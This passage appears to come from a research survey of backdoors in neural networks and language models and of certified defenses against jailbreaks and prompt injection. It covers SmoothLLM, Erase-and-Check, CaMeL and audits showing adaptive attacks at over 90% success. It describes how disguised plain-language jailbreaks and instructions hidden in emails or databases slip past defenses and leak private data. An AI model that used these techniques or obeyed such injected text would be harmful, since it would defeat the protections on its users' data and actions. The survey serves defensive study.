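Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison labels has much less power than one who trains the model. If a model can learn the trigger rule from poisoned labels, a defender with full access to the model and equally many labeled examples can recover the rule by running the same training, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found no backdoor that both worked and resisted recovery. The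 result assumes that the defender already has representative examples of triggered inputs, which in practice may come only from deliberate testing or from an investigation after an attack.

### Do these backdoors work in modern networks?

The strongest 2022 results covered only networks with one hidden layer, and for several years nobody had a practical version for deeper networks. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) applied the query-resistant backdoor to image classification, but its conclusion described the version that stays hidden when the weights are inspected as still limited to random Fourier features.

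Three papers from 2026 extend the idea to deeper networks, each with a significant restriction. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers, including vision transformers. On CIFAR-10 the backdoor worked at least 93% of the time, and three existing detectors did little better than guessing. Choudhary and colleagues also prove undetectability, assuming that sparse PCA is hard, but the proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original with random noise added. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object that such a noisy copy is not a naturally occurring model. This is a serious gap, because a buyer wants to know whether the model differs from an ordinary one. Eggen and colleagues built their own backdoors for two modern architectures,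 and none of five defenses removed them without ruining the model. However, they only conjecture that these backdoors are undetectable.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives the strongest proof, showing that even an inspector with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish its backdoored networks from honestly trained ones. The networks can be deep, but the first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the remaining layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The backdoor key gives its holder pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can find such pairs efficiently. A Lipschitz certificate would not reveal the backdoor, because it does not limit how close the outputs of distant inputs can be.

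Bogdanov and colleagues also report that an attacker without the key to the 2022 lattice-based backdoor can efficiently find better adversarial examples than the key provides, so the backdoor gives its owner no special power even though it is undetectable.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare their approach to washing your hands, which removes germs without anyone detecting them. Their method runs the model on random inputs and uses the outputs to work out the answer for the suspicious input, without running the model on that input directly.

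For example, suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 27 + 45, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks for 27 + 60, which is 87, and 45 − 60, which is 85 modulo 100. The user then asks for 87 + 85, which gives the right answer, 72, without ever asking for 27 + 45. The user asks the program three questions in each attempt, so an attempt fails at most 45% of the time, and a majority vote over many attempts is almost always right.

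This works for a classifier or another predictor only if the true answers follow a known kind of pattern that links the answer for one input to the answers for others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove results for answers that are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a function from a class that includes shallow decision trees. The proofs also assume particular distributions of inputs. They need no security assumption about the model itself, and the buyer can check the model's average accuracy with a modest random sample.

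The basic method for linear functions needs no labeled data, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of features. But it magnifies errors, so with n features, the model's error on most inputs must be about 20n times smaller than the error the buyer will accept, or about 2,000 times smaller for 100 features. Nobody has shown that the labels of photographs or text follow patterns this simple, so the method is still far from protecting the models people buy.

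Randomized smoothing also combines answers from many queries, but all the queries are close to the original input. A malicious trainer can corrupt the model's answers throughout that neighborhood without noticeably lowering its average accuracy, so the vote would be stable but wrong. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that smoothing can neutralize backdoors whose changes are much smaller than the noise. A trainer who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

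### Which of these attackers are plausible?

An attacker who supplies the model needs the least unusual access. Choudhary and colleagues note that anyone can publish a model on Hugging Face, a public repository, where others can download it immediately. The attack may not be very difficult technically either. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) reproduced the 2022 backdoor with ordinary numerical software, and their statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean models. These tests are much weaker evidence of undetectability than the theorem, and Collins and colleagues did not attempt to reproduce the argument that links detection to lattice problems. Few current products use random Fourier features, but an attacker may not need cryptography if buyers do little more than check accuracy.

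Poisoning is plausible wherever developers collect data from the internet or from paid strangers. Mehra and colleagues' attack is harder to carry out than this suggests, because the attacker must alter many images of one class and know enough about the rest of the training set to calculate the changes. They did not try it on ImageNet because of the computation required. The attack would be more useful to someone who wants to sabotage the model than to a criminal who wants one particular input to get through.

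Corrupt workers are a realistic concern in projects that let outsiders contribute computing power. When a company trains a model in its own data center, an attacker first has to take over a large share of the machines or their network connections, and with that much access may have easier ways to steal or alter the model.

There is a precedent for tampering with a random number generator, although this sounds like the least likely attack. The US National Security Agency promoted a generator called Dual EC, which became part of an official standard even though researchers had warned that it was unsound. The security company RSA made it the default in one of its software libraries, and documents leaked in 2013 described a secret program to weaken encryption standards. Dahiya and colleagues use this case to argue that their threat model is strong but not unrealistic. The case is good evidence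 that a government can corrupt a widely used generator, but weaker evidence that anyone would do so to inflate a robustness certificate, because stealing encryption keys is worth much more.

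## What changes when the attacker knows the defense?

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defense it faces. In the definition from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), the defender first specifies the defense completely, and the attacker then responds, limited only by the threat model. If the defender changes anything afterwards, the attacker can respond again.

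A test against known attacks reverses that order, because the attacks existed before the defense. Such a test can overstate robustness. The earlier linear classifier, with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, has a score of 5 at the input (2, 1). A tester who knows only attacks that change a single coordinate, by up to 1.2, can lower the score to 1.4 or 0.2, depending on the coordinate. The class never changes, so the tester reports that the classifier is robust at a distance of 1.2. But an attacker who knows w can move the input straight toward the boundary, and a step of 1.2 then lowers the score to −1, which changes the class.

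The certified radius of 1 doesn't have this weakness, because the proof covers every direction an attacker could choose. A certificate gives a lower limit on robustness, while a test gives only an upper limit, which a better attack can lower.

### Image defenses, 2018 to 2020

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust against an attacker with full access to the network, but none had a certificate. The researchers left out two papers with provable claims. Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, which deprive attackers of useful gradients without removing the adversarial examples. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. The designers of one randomized defense had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", but an attack that averaged over the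 randomness reduced its accuracy from 32.8% to zero. The two defenses that held up trained the network on adversarial examples.

By 2020, nearly all new defenses came with tests against adaptive attacks, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still circumvented all thirteen defenses they studied, using only well-known tools. Designers had often tested their defense with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adjusting the attack to fit. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, but language models can now design them.

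### Language models, 2025 and 2026

Researchers then repeated the mistake with language models, which face two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model break its rules. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested twelve defenses against adaptive attacks. The designers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Against one, MetaSecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

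An automated search for attacks on a defense called MELON succeeded 76% of the time with no information about how the defense worked, and 95% of the time with full information. Most of its success therefore came from persistent searching rather than from knowledge of the defense. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants in a public contest together succeeded in all of them.

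*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) used sixteen AI agents that shared notes as they searched, and tested them in 100 scenarios where the attacker tries to make a model use an unrelated tool. The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in 87% of the scenarios when the attacker had 150 attempts and in 66% with the full 320. When three less capable Gemini models attacked instead, Argon resisted in every scenario at 150 attempts, so a tester with only those attackers would have reported perfect robustness. When one of them could read Argon's reasoning, Argon resisted in only 92%.

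These numbers measure how well a model ignores injected instructions, not the danger to users. Kurakin and colleagues chose mostly harmless actions as the attacker's goals and turned off the Gemini models' external defenses in the main tests.

Defenses outside the model may do better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests of nine configurations against an adaptive attacker. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while ordinary program code that checked the model's output let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks were independent samples from a fixed source, the true leak rate would be below about 1 in 5,000 with 95% confidence. That estimate doesn't apply to an attacker who adapts, because the attacks no longer come from a fixed source. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses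 Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that confidence in external defenses is premature because researchers have mostly tested them on attacks chosen before the defense existed.

According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), no image defense yet offers a satisfactory combination of scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness for deployed systems that handle both images and text.

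### Deletion requests that depend on the model

Some guarantees fail as soon as people react to what a system publishes. Machine unlearning is an example. When people ask a company to delete their data, the company may also have to remove the data's influence from models it has already trained. Retraining from scratch after every request is expensive, so an unlearning algorithm updates the model more cheaply. It guarantees that, for any set E of possible models,

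Pr[updated model is in E] ≤ e^α · Pr[retrained model is in E] + β,

where α and β are small. If both are zero, the update is statistically identical to full retraining.

Like the voting defense against poisoning, a method called SISA trains a separate model on each part of the data. It splits the data at random. To delete a record, the company retrains only the model for the part that contained it. If people choose their deletion requests without regard to the published model, the split of the remaining records is still random, so α and β are both zero.

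*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) showed that this guarantee fails when deletion requests depend on what the model has revealed. This can happen without malice. If researchers publish a way to extract certain people's data from a model, those people are more likely to ask for deletion.

Their simplest counterexample splits data containing two copies of every record into three parts. Each part's model has memorized the labels of its own records and gives a dummy answer for everything else, so the vote is right only if the two copies of a record are in different parts. This happens about two-thirds of the time, or for about 200 of 300 pairs. If the company is asked to delete exactly those pairs, both copies of each remaining record are in the same part, and the vote is wrong on all 100. Full retraining would split the data again and get about 67 of the 100 right.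 Gupta and colleagues also found that SISA's guarantee failed for ordinary neural networks on three image collections when the company published each part's model.

The repair is to limit what the published predictions reveal about the algorithm's random choices, such as the split, because the original proof requires those choices to be independent of the deletion requests. Gupta and colleagues add noise to the vote so that changing any one random choice barely changes the probability of any published result. This property is called differential privacy, and two small numbers, ε and δ, measure its strength. People base their requests on the published results, so the requests can't reveal more about the random choices than the results do. A known theorem then limits how dependent the choices and the requests can be. The original guarantee still holds, but with α larger by an amount of order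 ε²k + k√(δ/ε), where k is the number of parts. β and the small probability that the guarantee fails altogether also increase.

Each prediction uses up some of the privacy allowance. When it runs out, the company has to retrain from scratch with new random choices. Gupta and colleagues concede that in most realistic settings their theorem gives no useful guarantee, because the constants are too large. In their experiments, much less noise than the theorem requires stopped their own attack and reduced accuracy modestly. But this tested only one known attack, and others might still succeed. Unlearning methods that use no randomness, or that draw it only after a request arrives, don't need this repair.

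*Forget Unlearning* (2022) raises the deeper objection that even an algorithm that meets the adaptive definition may not meaningfully delete anything. Someone who learns a record's contents before its deletion can put the same information back into the data set through later edits. Preventing this requires differential privacy for the records themselves, but Gupta and colleagues' noise protects only the algorithm's random choices.

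### Certificates as a guide for attackers

A certificate also gives an attacker information. The attacker can skip searching within the certified radius of the original input. The certificate of an altered input helps too. In the linear example, the altered point (0.2, −1.4) was three units from the original and had a certified radius of 2. From those two numbers alone, an attacker can tell that some points little more than one unit from the original are misclassified.

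Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, used this information to find smaller adversarial changes. They attacked smoothed classifiers and compared their attack with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method. The table gives the results for noise of σ = 0.5, with the median ℓ₂ size of the successful changes.

| Data set | Success rate, using certificates | Success rate, PGD | Median change, using certificates | Median change, PGD |
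|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 91% | 2.02 | 2.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 92% | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| ImageNet | 63% | 82% | 1.14 | 2.05 |

On the two smaller data sets, using the certificates reduced the median change by about a tenth, with almost the same success rate. The ImageNet medians are harder to compare because they cover only successful attacks, and the certificate-guided attack failed on many more images. If the images it failed on were the more robust ones, its median would be lower for that reason alone. The certificate-guided attack took about 4.5 seconds per ImageNet image instead of 51.

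None of this invalidates a certificate, because every successful change was larger than the certified radius. Cullen, Liu and colleagues propose that systems release only the predicted class, since anyone who knows the vote shares and σ can calculate the radius even if it is hidden. They did not test how well this works, and they expect a determined attacker could still build a substitute model to practice on. Secrecy also does nothing against an attacker who already has the model and can run the certifier, and certificates are supposed to withstand such an attacker.

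### Settings that suit the proof and settings that suit the defense

Large smoothing certificates need a lot of noise and many noisy copies. In *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) tested 200 ImageNet pictures and found that less noise and fewer copies worked better against three existing attacks that use only the predicted label. With noise of σ = 0.05, the classifier lost about 3% of its accuracy. Raising σ to 0.15 increased the loss to 12% and produced larger certificates, but made the attacks only slightly harder.

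Using fewer noisy copies made all three attacks less effective. With few copies, the vote near the decision boundary changes at random from one query to the next. This randomness causes errors in the attacks' estimates of the boundary's precise location.

This is weak evidence for choosing few copies, because nobody had adapted the attacks to smoothing. Athalye and colleagues had already broken defenses that relied mainly on randomness to confuse attacks. The size of the successful changes also suggests that better-informed attackers would do more damage. In Maho and colleagues' tests, successful changes were at least 30 times the certified radius. Cullen, Liu and colleagues' attack, which used gradients and certificates, typically needed changes a little over twice the certified radius on ImageNet at σ = 0.5. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different networks and noise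 levels. Still, a defender who tunes the settings against weak attacks may give up certified protection for an advantage that disappears once the attacker adapts.

### Forcing the certifier to abstain

A system that relies on certificates also needs a plan for inputs it cannot certify. It typically abstains and passes them to a fallback, such as a human reviewer or a simpler program. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) studies an attacker who tries to overload the fallback. A backdoor planted during training makes certification fail whenever a chosen trigger appears in the input, so the attacker doesn't need a false certificate.

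In the MNIST tests, the trigger was a small white square in the corner of the image. Adding poisoned images equal to 0.5% of the training set reduced the share of triggered images that received certificates from 88.3% to 8.9%, so the fallback would have to handle 911 of every 1,000 triggered images instead of 117. Ordinary images were almost unaffected, so a routine evaluation would not reveal the backdoor.

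The paper's abstract attributes a drop of up to 95 percentage points to 1% poisoning, but that figure comes from a stronger attacker who controls the whole training process. That attacker's network still classified 98.6% of the triggered images correctly, so even someone who knew the trigger would not notice the problem by checking accuracy alone.

Poisoning had less effect on networks trained for certification at large radii. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05, 93.6% of triggered images still received certificates, but the networks' accuracy on triggered images, averaged over all the radii tested, was only 8.8%. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that the training rewards stability so strongly that the network gives arbitrary labels with high confidence. The system would then accept certified wrong answers rather than send many more inputs to the fallback.

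One example is an app store that scans submissions for malware and sends those it cannot certify to human reviewers. If an attacker hides the trigger in a widely used software library, reviewers could face so many apps that new releases stop. The attacker needs some influence over the training data as well as the inputs, which is plausible because such scanners learn from public malware collections.

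Lorenz and colleagues tried three existing backdoor defenses. Two failed to detect the backdoor. The third, which removes inactive units from the network, raised the certified share of triggered images from 15.6% to 38.0% at best, compared with 90.8% for ordinary images. The researchers recommend building a fallback that can handle the system's full load. They also call for a proven limit on how often an attacker can force the system to abstain, ideally combined with guarantees against tampering during training.

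## Do certified defenses for language models hold against plain-language attacks?

A certificate for an image classifier assumes a limit on how much an attacker can change an image. That assumption fits jailbreaks poorly, because the attacker writes the whole prompt and has no reason to keep the changes small or hidden. Two certified defenses from 2023 instead assume that the attacker adds a string of text to a harmful request.

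The assumption fitted the best-known automated attack of the time, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for a suffix, usually gibberish, that makes the model comply. But many jailbreaks are ordinary prose, such as a role-play or a hypothetical scenario, with no gibberish for a defense to damage or remove.

### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapted randomized smoothing to text. It makes several copies of a prompt, replaces some randomly chosen characters in each, and runs the model on every copy. A separate program classifies each response as a jailbreak or not, and SmoothLLM returns a response that matches the majority classification.

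The guarantee assumes that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails exactly when at least k characters of the suffix change. Let α be the probability that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. The probability that the defense succeeds is then

Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. This is simply the chance that at least half the copies fail. To find α, suppose the prompt has m characters, the suffix has s of them, and SmoothLLM replaces M. Then

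α = Σ [C(s, i) · C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M)] · βᵢ, summed from i = k to the smaller of M and s.

The bracket is the probability that exactly i replacements fall in the suffix. βᵢ is the probability that at least k of those i characters really change, since a random replacement sometimes matches the old character. (Robey and colleagues print C(M, i) where C(s, i) belongs, apparently by mistake.)

Suppose a publisher's chatbot must not reveal the murderer in a detective novel. A reader types the 10-character request "Who did it", followed by 10 characters of gibberish that make the chatbot answer. Changing any one character of the gibberish makes the attack fail, so k = 1. If SmoothLLM replaces 2 of the 20 characters at random, the chance that neither is in the gibberish is (10/20) × (9/19), or about 0.24. The chance α that the attack fails on a single copy is therefore about 0.76, ignoring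 replacements that match the old character. A majority vote of 3 copies then stops the attack about 86% of the time, and a vote of 11 copies about 97%.

The reader could instead claim to be a proofreader checking the last chapter. Replacing two letters of that claim barely affects its meaning, so α is close to zero and adding more copies doesn't help.

In Robey and colleagues' tests, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on the Vicuna model and 51% on Llama 2. SmoothLLM with more than six copies reduced both rates below 1%. Against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model writes and revises the prompts, SmoothLLM halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4 and reduced it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. The theorem doesn't explain this benefit, because PAIR's prompts need not contain a fragile suffix. Robey and colleagues call k-instability a "simplifying" assumption.

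### Erase-and-Check

In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) put a safety filter in front of the model. Their method, Erase-and-Check, runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token (a word or piece of a word), then without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

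If the attacker added a suffix of at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions must be the original request. For a request P and a suffix S, the theorem is

E[EC(P + S)] ≥ E[h(P)] for every S of at most d tokens,

where h(P) is 1 if the filter flags P and 0 otherwise, EC is the same for the whole procedure, and E is the average over a collection of harmful requests.

For example, a reader might send the publisher's chatbot the prompt "Reveal the murderer lamp seven blue", where the last three words are the attack. If each word is one token and d = 3, the filter checks "Reveal the murderer". If d = 2, the shortest version it checks still contains "lamp", and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the filter will flag that version.

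Kumar and colleagues could therefore measure certified accuracy by testing the filter on unaltered requests, without running any attacks. A filter based on Llama 2 flagged 92% of 520 harmful requests, and a smaller filter trained for the task flagged all 120 in its test set. Without the erasing step, GCG could get every harmful request past the smaller filter by adding 12 tokens.

The theorem covers only harmful requests, so a filter that blocked everything would have perfect certified accuracy. Kumar and colleagues also tested safe prompts, and the two versions of the filter let through at least 97% and 98% of them. Other variants of the method handle tokens inserted anywhere in the request, but the number of altered requests to check grows quickly. Allowing for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt.

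The proofreader's story has no suffix to erase. The theorem still applies if the whole story counts as P and S is empty, but then it guarantees only that Erase-and-Check does at least as well as the filter alone. The 92% and 100% figures come from openly harmful requests, so they don't measure how often a filter recognizes a disguised one. Kumar and colleagues suggest future work on certificates that cover changes to the request itself.

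### An audit with predictions made in advance

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested these defenses on plain-language jailbreaks. They collected 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources, adding some of their own, and ran them on six open-weight (publicly downloadable) models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They wrote down each defense's main assumption and, before inspecting the results, fixed a prediction of what would happen if the attacks violated it.

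Only SmoothLLM and Erase-and-Check had theorems about single-message jailbreaks. The table also includes three defenses whose designers reported only experimental results against jailbreaks.

| Defense | Assumption about the attack | Prediction if the assumption fails | Mean attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 13.33% |
| SmoothLLM | A few character changes to a suffix disable it | Success at or above the undefended rate | 15.17% |
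| Erase-and-Check | It is a suffix of limited length | Same success at every erasure depth | 13.16% |
| Semantic Smoothing | Rewording the prompt disables it | Success at or above the undefended rate | 16.00% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Hiding words and having the model fill them in removes it | Success depends on the model | 10.66% |
| Perplexity filtering | Its text is statistically unusual | Almost no detections | 11.53% |

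Pratap and colleagues ran SmoothLLM with 10 copies of each prompt and replaced 10% of the characters in each copy. For Erase-and-Check, they erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, and the attack success rate was 13.16% at all three settings. The 50% setting removed an average of 198 tokens, far more than the 20 or 30 in Kumar and colleagues' main tests. The perplexity filter, which flags improbable text, detected no attacks in 3,000 tests.

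The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 43% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | 11% |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pratap and colleagues conclude that, for single messages, the choice of model matters more than the choice of defense. In a separate test with requests split across several messages, a monitor that checks whole conversations missed most of the successful attacks.

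They also conclude that a defense can do harm, because SmoothLLM raised attack success on Phi-4 by 14 percentage points. They suggest that random typing errors disrupt the wording the model had learned to refuse while leaving the meaning clear. The increase is statistically significant on its own (p ≈ 0.03), but they made 30 such comparisons, so one or two results this strong would be likely by chance, and they did not correct for this.

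### How strong is the audit's evidence?

The audit doesn't refute either theorem. Both are conditional, and the attacks lay outside their conditions.

Without a defense, four of the six models refused every prompt, so they are a poor test of whether a defense helps. They also can't be used to test k-instability, which Robey and colleagues define only for prompts that jailbreak the undefended model. On the other two, Granite and Phi-4, the attacks succeeded a combined 80 times out of 200 without a defense, 87 with SmoothLLM and 63 with Erase-and-Check. Erase-and-Check may have helped a little on these two models, although a difference of this size could be chance.

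Erase-and-Check's average stayed near the undefended rate only because attack success rose on three models that had refused everything. That rise is hard to attribute to the defense, which can block a prompt but can't make a model more willing to answer it. The 11-point increase on DeepSeek-R1 probably reflects random variation between runs or a difference in how the researchers scored the responses. Either would make one- or two-point changes in the averages meaningless.

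Llama Guard 3, an automated judge, labeled the responses, and three people checked a subset. Robey and colleagues had found that some judges mislabel a reply as a jailbreak when it only describes the prompt as a jumble of words. If Llama Guard 3 does the same, its labels would overstate attack success under SmoothLLM, which jumbles prompts.

The attackers were also weak, because they used prompts already in circulation and did not know which defense they faced. Attackers who adapt to the defense have broken most of the language-model defenses that researchers have tested. Model developers may also have trained models to refuse well-known prompts. The audit therefore gives better evidence that these defenses fail to stop ordinary plain-language attacks than of how often a determined attacker would succeed.

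### A probabilistic certificate for SmoothLLM

The k-unstable assumption is too strict even for the gibberish suffixes it describes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, changed more and more characters of the suffix and found that attack success faded gradually instead of dropping to zero. They propose a weaker assumption, called (k, ε)-instability. Once at least k characters of the suffix have changed, the attack may still succeed, but with probability at most ε. This gives

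α ≥ (1 − ε) · Pr[at least k changes fall in the suffix],

and the voting formula stays the same. In the detective-novel example, setting ε = 0.1 lowers the guaranteed success of an 11-copy vote from about 97% to about 91%.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra choose k and ε from a curve fitted to test results. For GCG on Llama 2 with random character replacements, the fitted success rate after k changes is 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013. An organization that accepts ε = 0.05 would need k = 6, where the curve gives about 0.044. The curve never falls below 0.013, so no value of k would satisfy the original assumption.

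The new guarantee assumes that the fitted curve describes the attacks the system will face. Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested two attacks on two models with 7 billion parameters, and they caution that the curve may not carry over to others. The definition also applies to each suffix, while the curve averages over many. If one suffix in twenty survived every change and the other nineteen survived none, the average would be 5%, but the vote would never stop the one that survived.

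For plain-language attacks, ε could be close to 1, which would reduce the guaranteed α to almost zero. The certificate would reflect this only if the defender had measured ε on such attacks.

### Counting altered words

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) certifies a defense against changes to a limited number of tokens anywhere in the user's message. The method hides a random selection of tokens many times, uses a specially trained model to judge whether the remaining text is harmful each time, and takes a vote over the results. It assumes the attacker can't change the fixed text the application places around the message.

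The proof depends on ρ, the probability that a selection contains no altered token. If a message has 10 tokens, the method keeps 7 and the attacker alters 1, then ρ = 0.3. The attacker can therefore influence 70% of the votes. According to the proof, the winning label is safe only if its lead, as a share of all votes, is more than 2(1 − ρ). In this example the lead would have to exceed 1.4, which is impossible because it can't be more than 1.

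The theorem as printed requires a lead of only 1 − 2ρ, or 0.4, but this condition doesn't follow from the proof. A vote of 75% to 25% meets it, yet the attacker could reduce the winner's share to 5%. So this theorem is false as stated, unlike those for SmoothLLM and Erase-and-Check.

The error undermines the main results. Cheng and colleagues report an average certified radius of about 14 or 15 tokens when the method keeps 70% of the message. Under the condition that the proof supports, that setting can't certify the model against even one altered token. Doing so requires hiding more than half the message. Keeping only 10% could certify against up to six altered tokens, but in their tests the model then scored 34.2% on a general knowledge exam, compared with 68.3% when the method kept 90%. The low attack success rates they measured, such as 1.2% for GCG, don't depend on the theorem, but they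 aren't guarantees.

Even a corrected certificate would cover few plain-language attacks, because rephrasing a request changes most of its words. The proof also compares messages position by position, so adding one word at the start can count as changing nearly every word after it.

### Limiting what untrusted text can do

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025 to protect AI agents from prompt injection. The system does not rely on assumptions about how an attack is worded. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how the system builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two language models.

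Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. A privileged model, which receives only this request, writes a program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder. A quarantined model, which can't use any tools, reads the email and returns an address. Instructions hidden in the email can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model never receives the email.

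An attacker can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's own address. CaMeL therefore tags each value with its source and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes. Before each action, CaMeL checks the tags against a security policy. A policy might allow messages to known addresses and require the user's approval for any others.

This control over the agent's actions holds even if the hidden text completely fools the quarantined model. But CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, so it doesn't protect against a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker.

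### Limits of CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues write that prompt injection attacks "are not fully solved". Someone has to write and maintain the security policies, and users who must approve too many actions may start approving everything.

CaMeL's data tracking is also weaker than its separation of the two models. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out that CaMeL has no soundness theorem, and they found ways for secret information to escape its tracking. The information can leak through steps a program skips and through ordinary code outside the part CaMeL monitors. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) had already warned that the restricted Python used for the programs makes strong guarantees about information flow difficult.

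Garby and colleagues built an alternative, a small programming language in which every value carries a label, and used the proof checker Lean to prove that it tracks these labels soundly. The proof still allows information to leak through whether a program finishes. On a set of simulated banking tasks, their agent resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's performance.

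Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because they normally look at the screen before choosing each action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan in advance, with branches for the situations the agent might meet. Their agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard set of computer tasks. An attacker can't add actions to the plan, but a fake button can mislead the model that reads the screen and steer the agent into a harmful branch. Policies do little to prevent this, because a click at a given position could do almost anything.

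CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when several protected agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which one agent gives tasks to others. Each receiving agent treats the task's wording as a trusted request from the user, but that wording may include text another agent took from an untrusted source. In the paper's demonstration, hidden instructions in a database made such a system send private data to an outsider, even though every agent used CaMeL.

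The repair by Peters-Gill and colleagues sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately and 0.0% with the repair. The repaired system completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest for the strongest models. They ran these tests without security policies, so protection against attacks that alter only the data, such as a changed email address, would depend on policies that someone still has to write.

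## What do proposed safety guarantees for advanced AI assume?

CaMeL limits an agent by checking its actions against a policy, even if hidden text has fooled one of its models. Guaranteed Safe AI is a proposal to control far more capable systems in a similar way, using mathematical guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name for a family of existing research plans. The paper argues that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI, because testers may miss a dangerous failure that the AI or an attacker later finds.

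### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of the environment, including how the AI's actions affect it. The specification formally defines acceptable behavior. The verifier produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The term "verifier" here covers more than a program that checks neural networks.

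A warehouse robot's world model might assume that the robot needs 1 second and 1 meter to stop, and that people move at no more than 2 meters per second. The specification might be that the robot never touches a person while it is moving. During the second it takes to stop, the robot advances 1 meter and a person can move 2 meters toward it. A verifier could therefore prove that the robot is safe if it starts braking whenever someone is 3 meters away.

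If someone runs toward the robot at 4 meters per second, the necessary distance is 5 meters. The proof is correct, but it doesn't apply to this person. The robot could also meet the specification while blocking a fire exit.

In Dalrymple and colleagues' formal version, a policy π is a rule for choosing actions from past observations, and m is the world model. The strongest practical form of the claim is:

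According to m, the probability that π violates the specification is at most p.

If p is the probability of a violation, a formal proof that violations are impossible is the case p = 0. The definition also allows weaker guarantees, such as an estimate of p that is certain to become accurate only with unlimited computation. Society is supposed to decide how large p may be, ideally through collective deliberation.

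The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues don't require exact predictions, so the model can allow a set of possible behaviors, as the robot's model does for people walking at different speeds. The verifier then has to prove safety for every behavior in the set. As with bound propagation, it can't prove anything useful if the limits are too loose. A model that lets people do anything physically possible would be sound, but the verifier could prove few useful robots safe under it.

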